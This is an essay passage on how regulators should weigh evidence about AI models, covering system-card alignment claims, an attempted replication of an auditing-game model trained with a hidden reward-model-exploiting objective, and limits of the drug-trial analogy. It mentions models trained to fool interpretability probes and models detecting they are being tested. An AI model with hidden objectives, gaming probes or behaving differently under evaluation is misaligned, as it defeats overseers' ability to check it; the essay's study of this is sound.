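Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Read literally, this means that such properties are absent. Tests can more easily support the narrower claim that Anthropic looked for them and found none, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find them if they existed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the card for an earlier model, points out that many of the evaluators were models from the same family as the one under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

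### Independent reproduction

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which an outside assessor reruns the developer's experiments on secure hardware, with a fixed limit on computation, and publishes the result even if the experiments fail. They acknowledge that a developer could train a model to pass, for example by giving it activity that satisfies the probe but does not affect its decisions.

An attempt to rebuild the model from the Marks audit suggests why reproduction matters. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used the same documents about reward models but started from a different language model and simplified the training. Two ways of prompting the original model had revealed information about its objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but both revealed almost nothing in the new model.

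The researchers found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the new model exploited a bias. In the model before this training, though, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so the label "exploiting a bias" would be wrong for many inputs. Some of the researchers had also worked on the original audit, and the team rebuilt the model but did not repeat the blind search. Their work is a useful check, but a regulator would want one from people with no stake in the first result.

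### Medicines without a known mechanism

Perhaps a regulator shouldn't ask for any of this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that no one is yet certain how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were justified in using these treatments because they had evidence that they worked. London argues that medical AI should likewise require evidence that it is accurate for a particular use. Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), adds that "interpretability" has no clear meaning and that people can often achieve what they want from it, such as detecting discrimination, by other means.

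In medicine, too, knowing how a treatment works is not enough to show that it helps patients. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs would save the lives of heart-attack survivors. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more of the patients who took them died than of those given a placebo. Similarly, a regulator who knew that the X-ray network relies on the lesion would still not know whether using the network helps patients.

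The analogy fits the X-ray network well because the network has one purpose and doctors can compare its scores with biopsies. A trial at other hospitals could also expose a shortcut based on scanner marks, as long as those marks don't correlate with cancer there. But the trial could miss rare failures, just as a drug trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects 1 in 5,000. Regulators keep collecting reports on drugs after approval for this reason, and they could do the same for networks.

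The comparison with drugs fails in other respects. A company can retrain a network after its trial, whereas a tablet sold next year will contain the same molecule that was tested. A hospital can change the images a network receives within a week by replacing its scanners, but human bodies don't change that fast. An attacker can calculate a tiny change to an X-ray file that makes the network fail, and nobody can do that to a patient to make a drug fail. A language model may be able to detect that it is in a trial, which a drug can't do. A general-purpose model also has no single outcome for a trial to measure. The case for internal evidence is therefore much stronger for such models than for the X-ray network, although the evidence is no easier to obtain.

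London's argument is about what regulators should demand. It doesn't address how well a company must support the claims it chooses to make. A manufacturer can sell a drug without knowing how it works, but a successful trial doesn't entitle it to advertise a mechanism. The X-ray company could delete its sentence about scanner marks and submit a good trial instead. If it keeps the sentence, a high accuracy score isn't enough, and it needs evidence about scanner marks.
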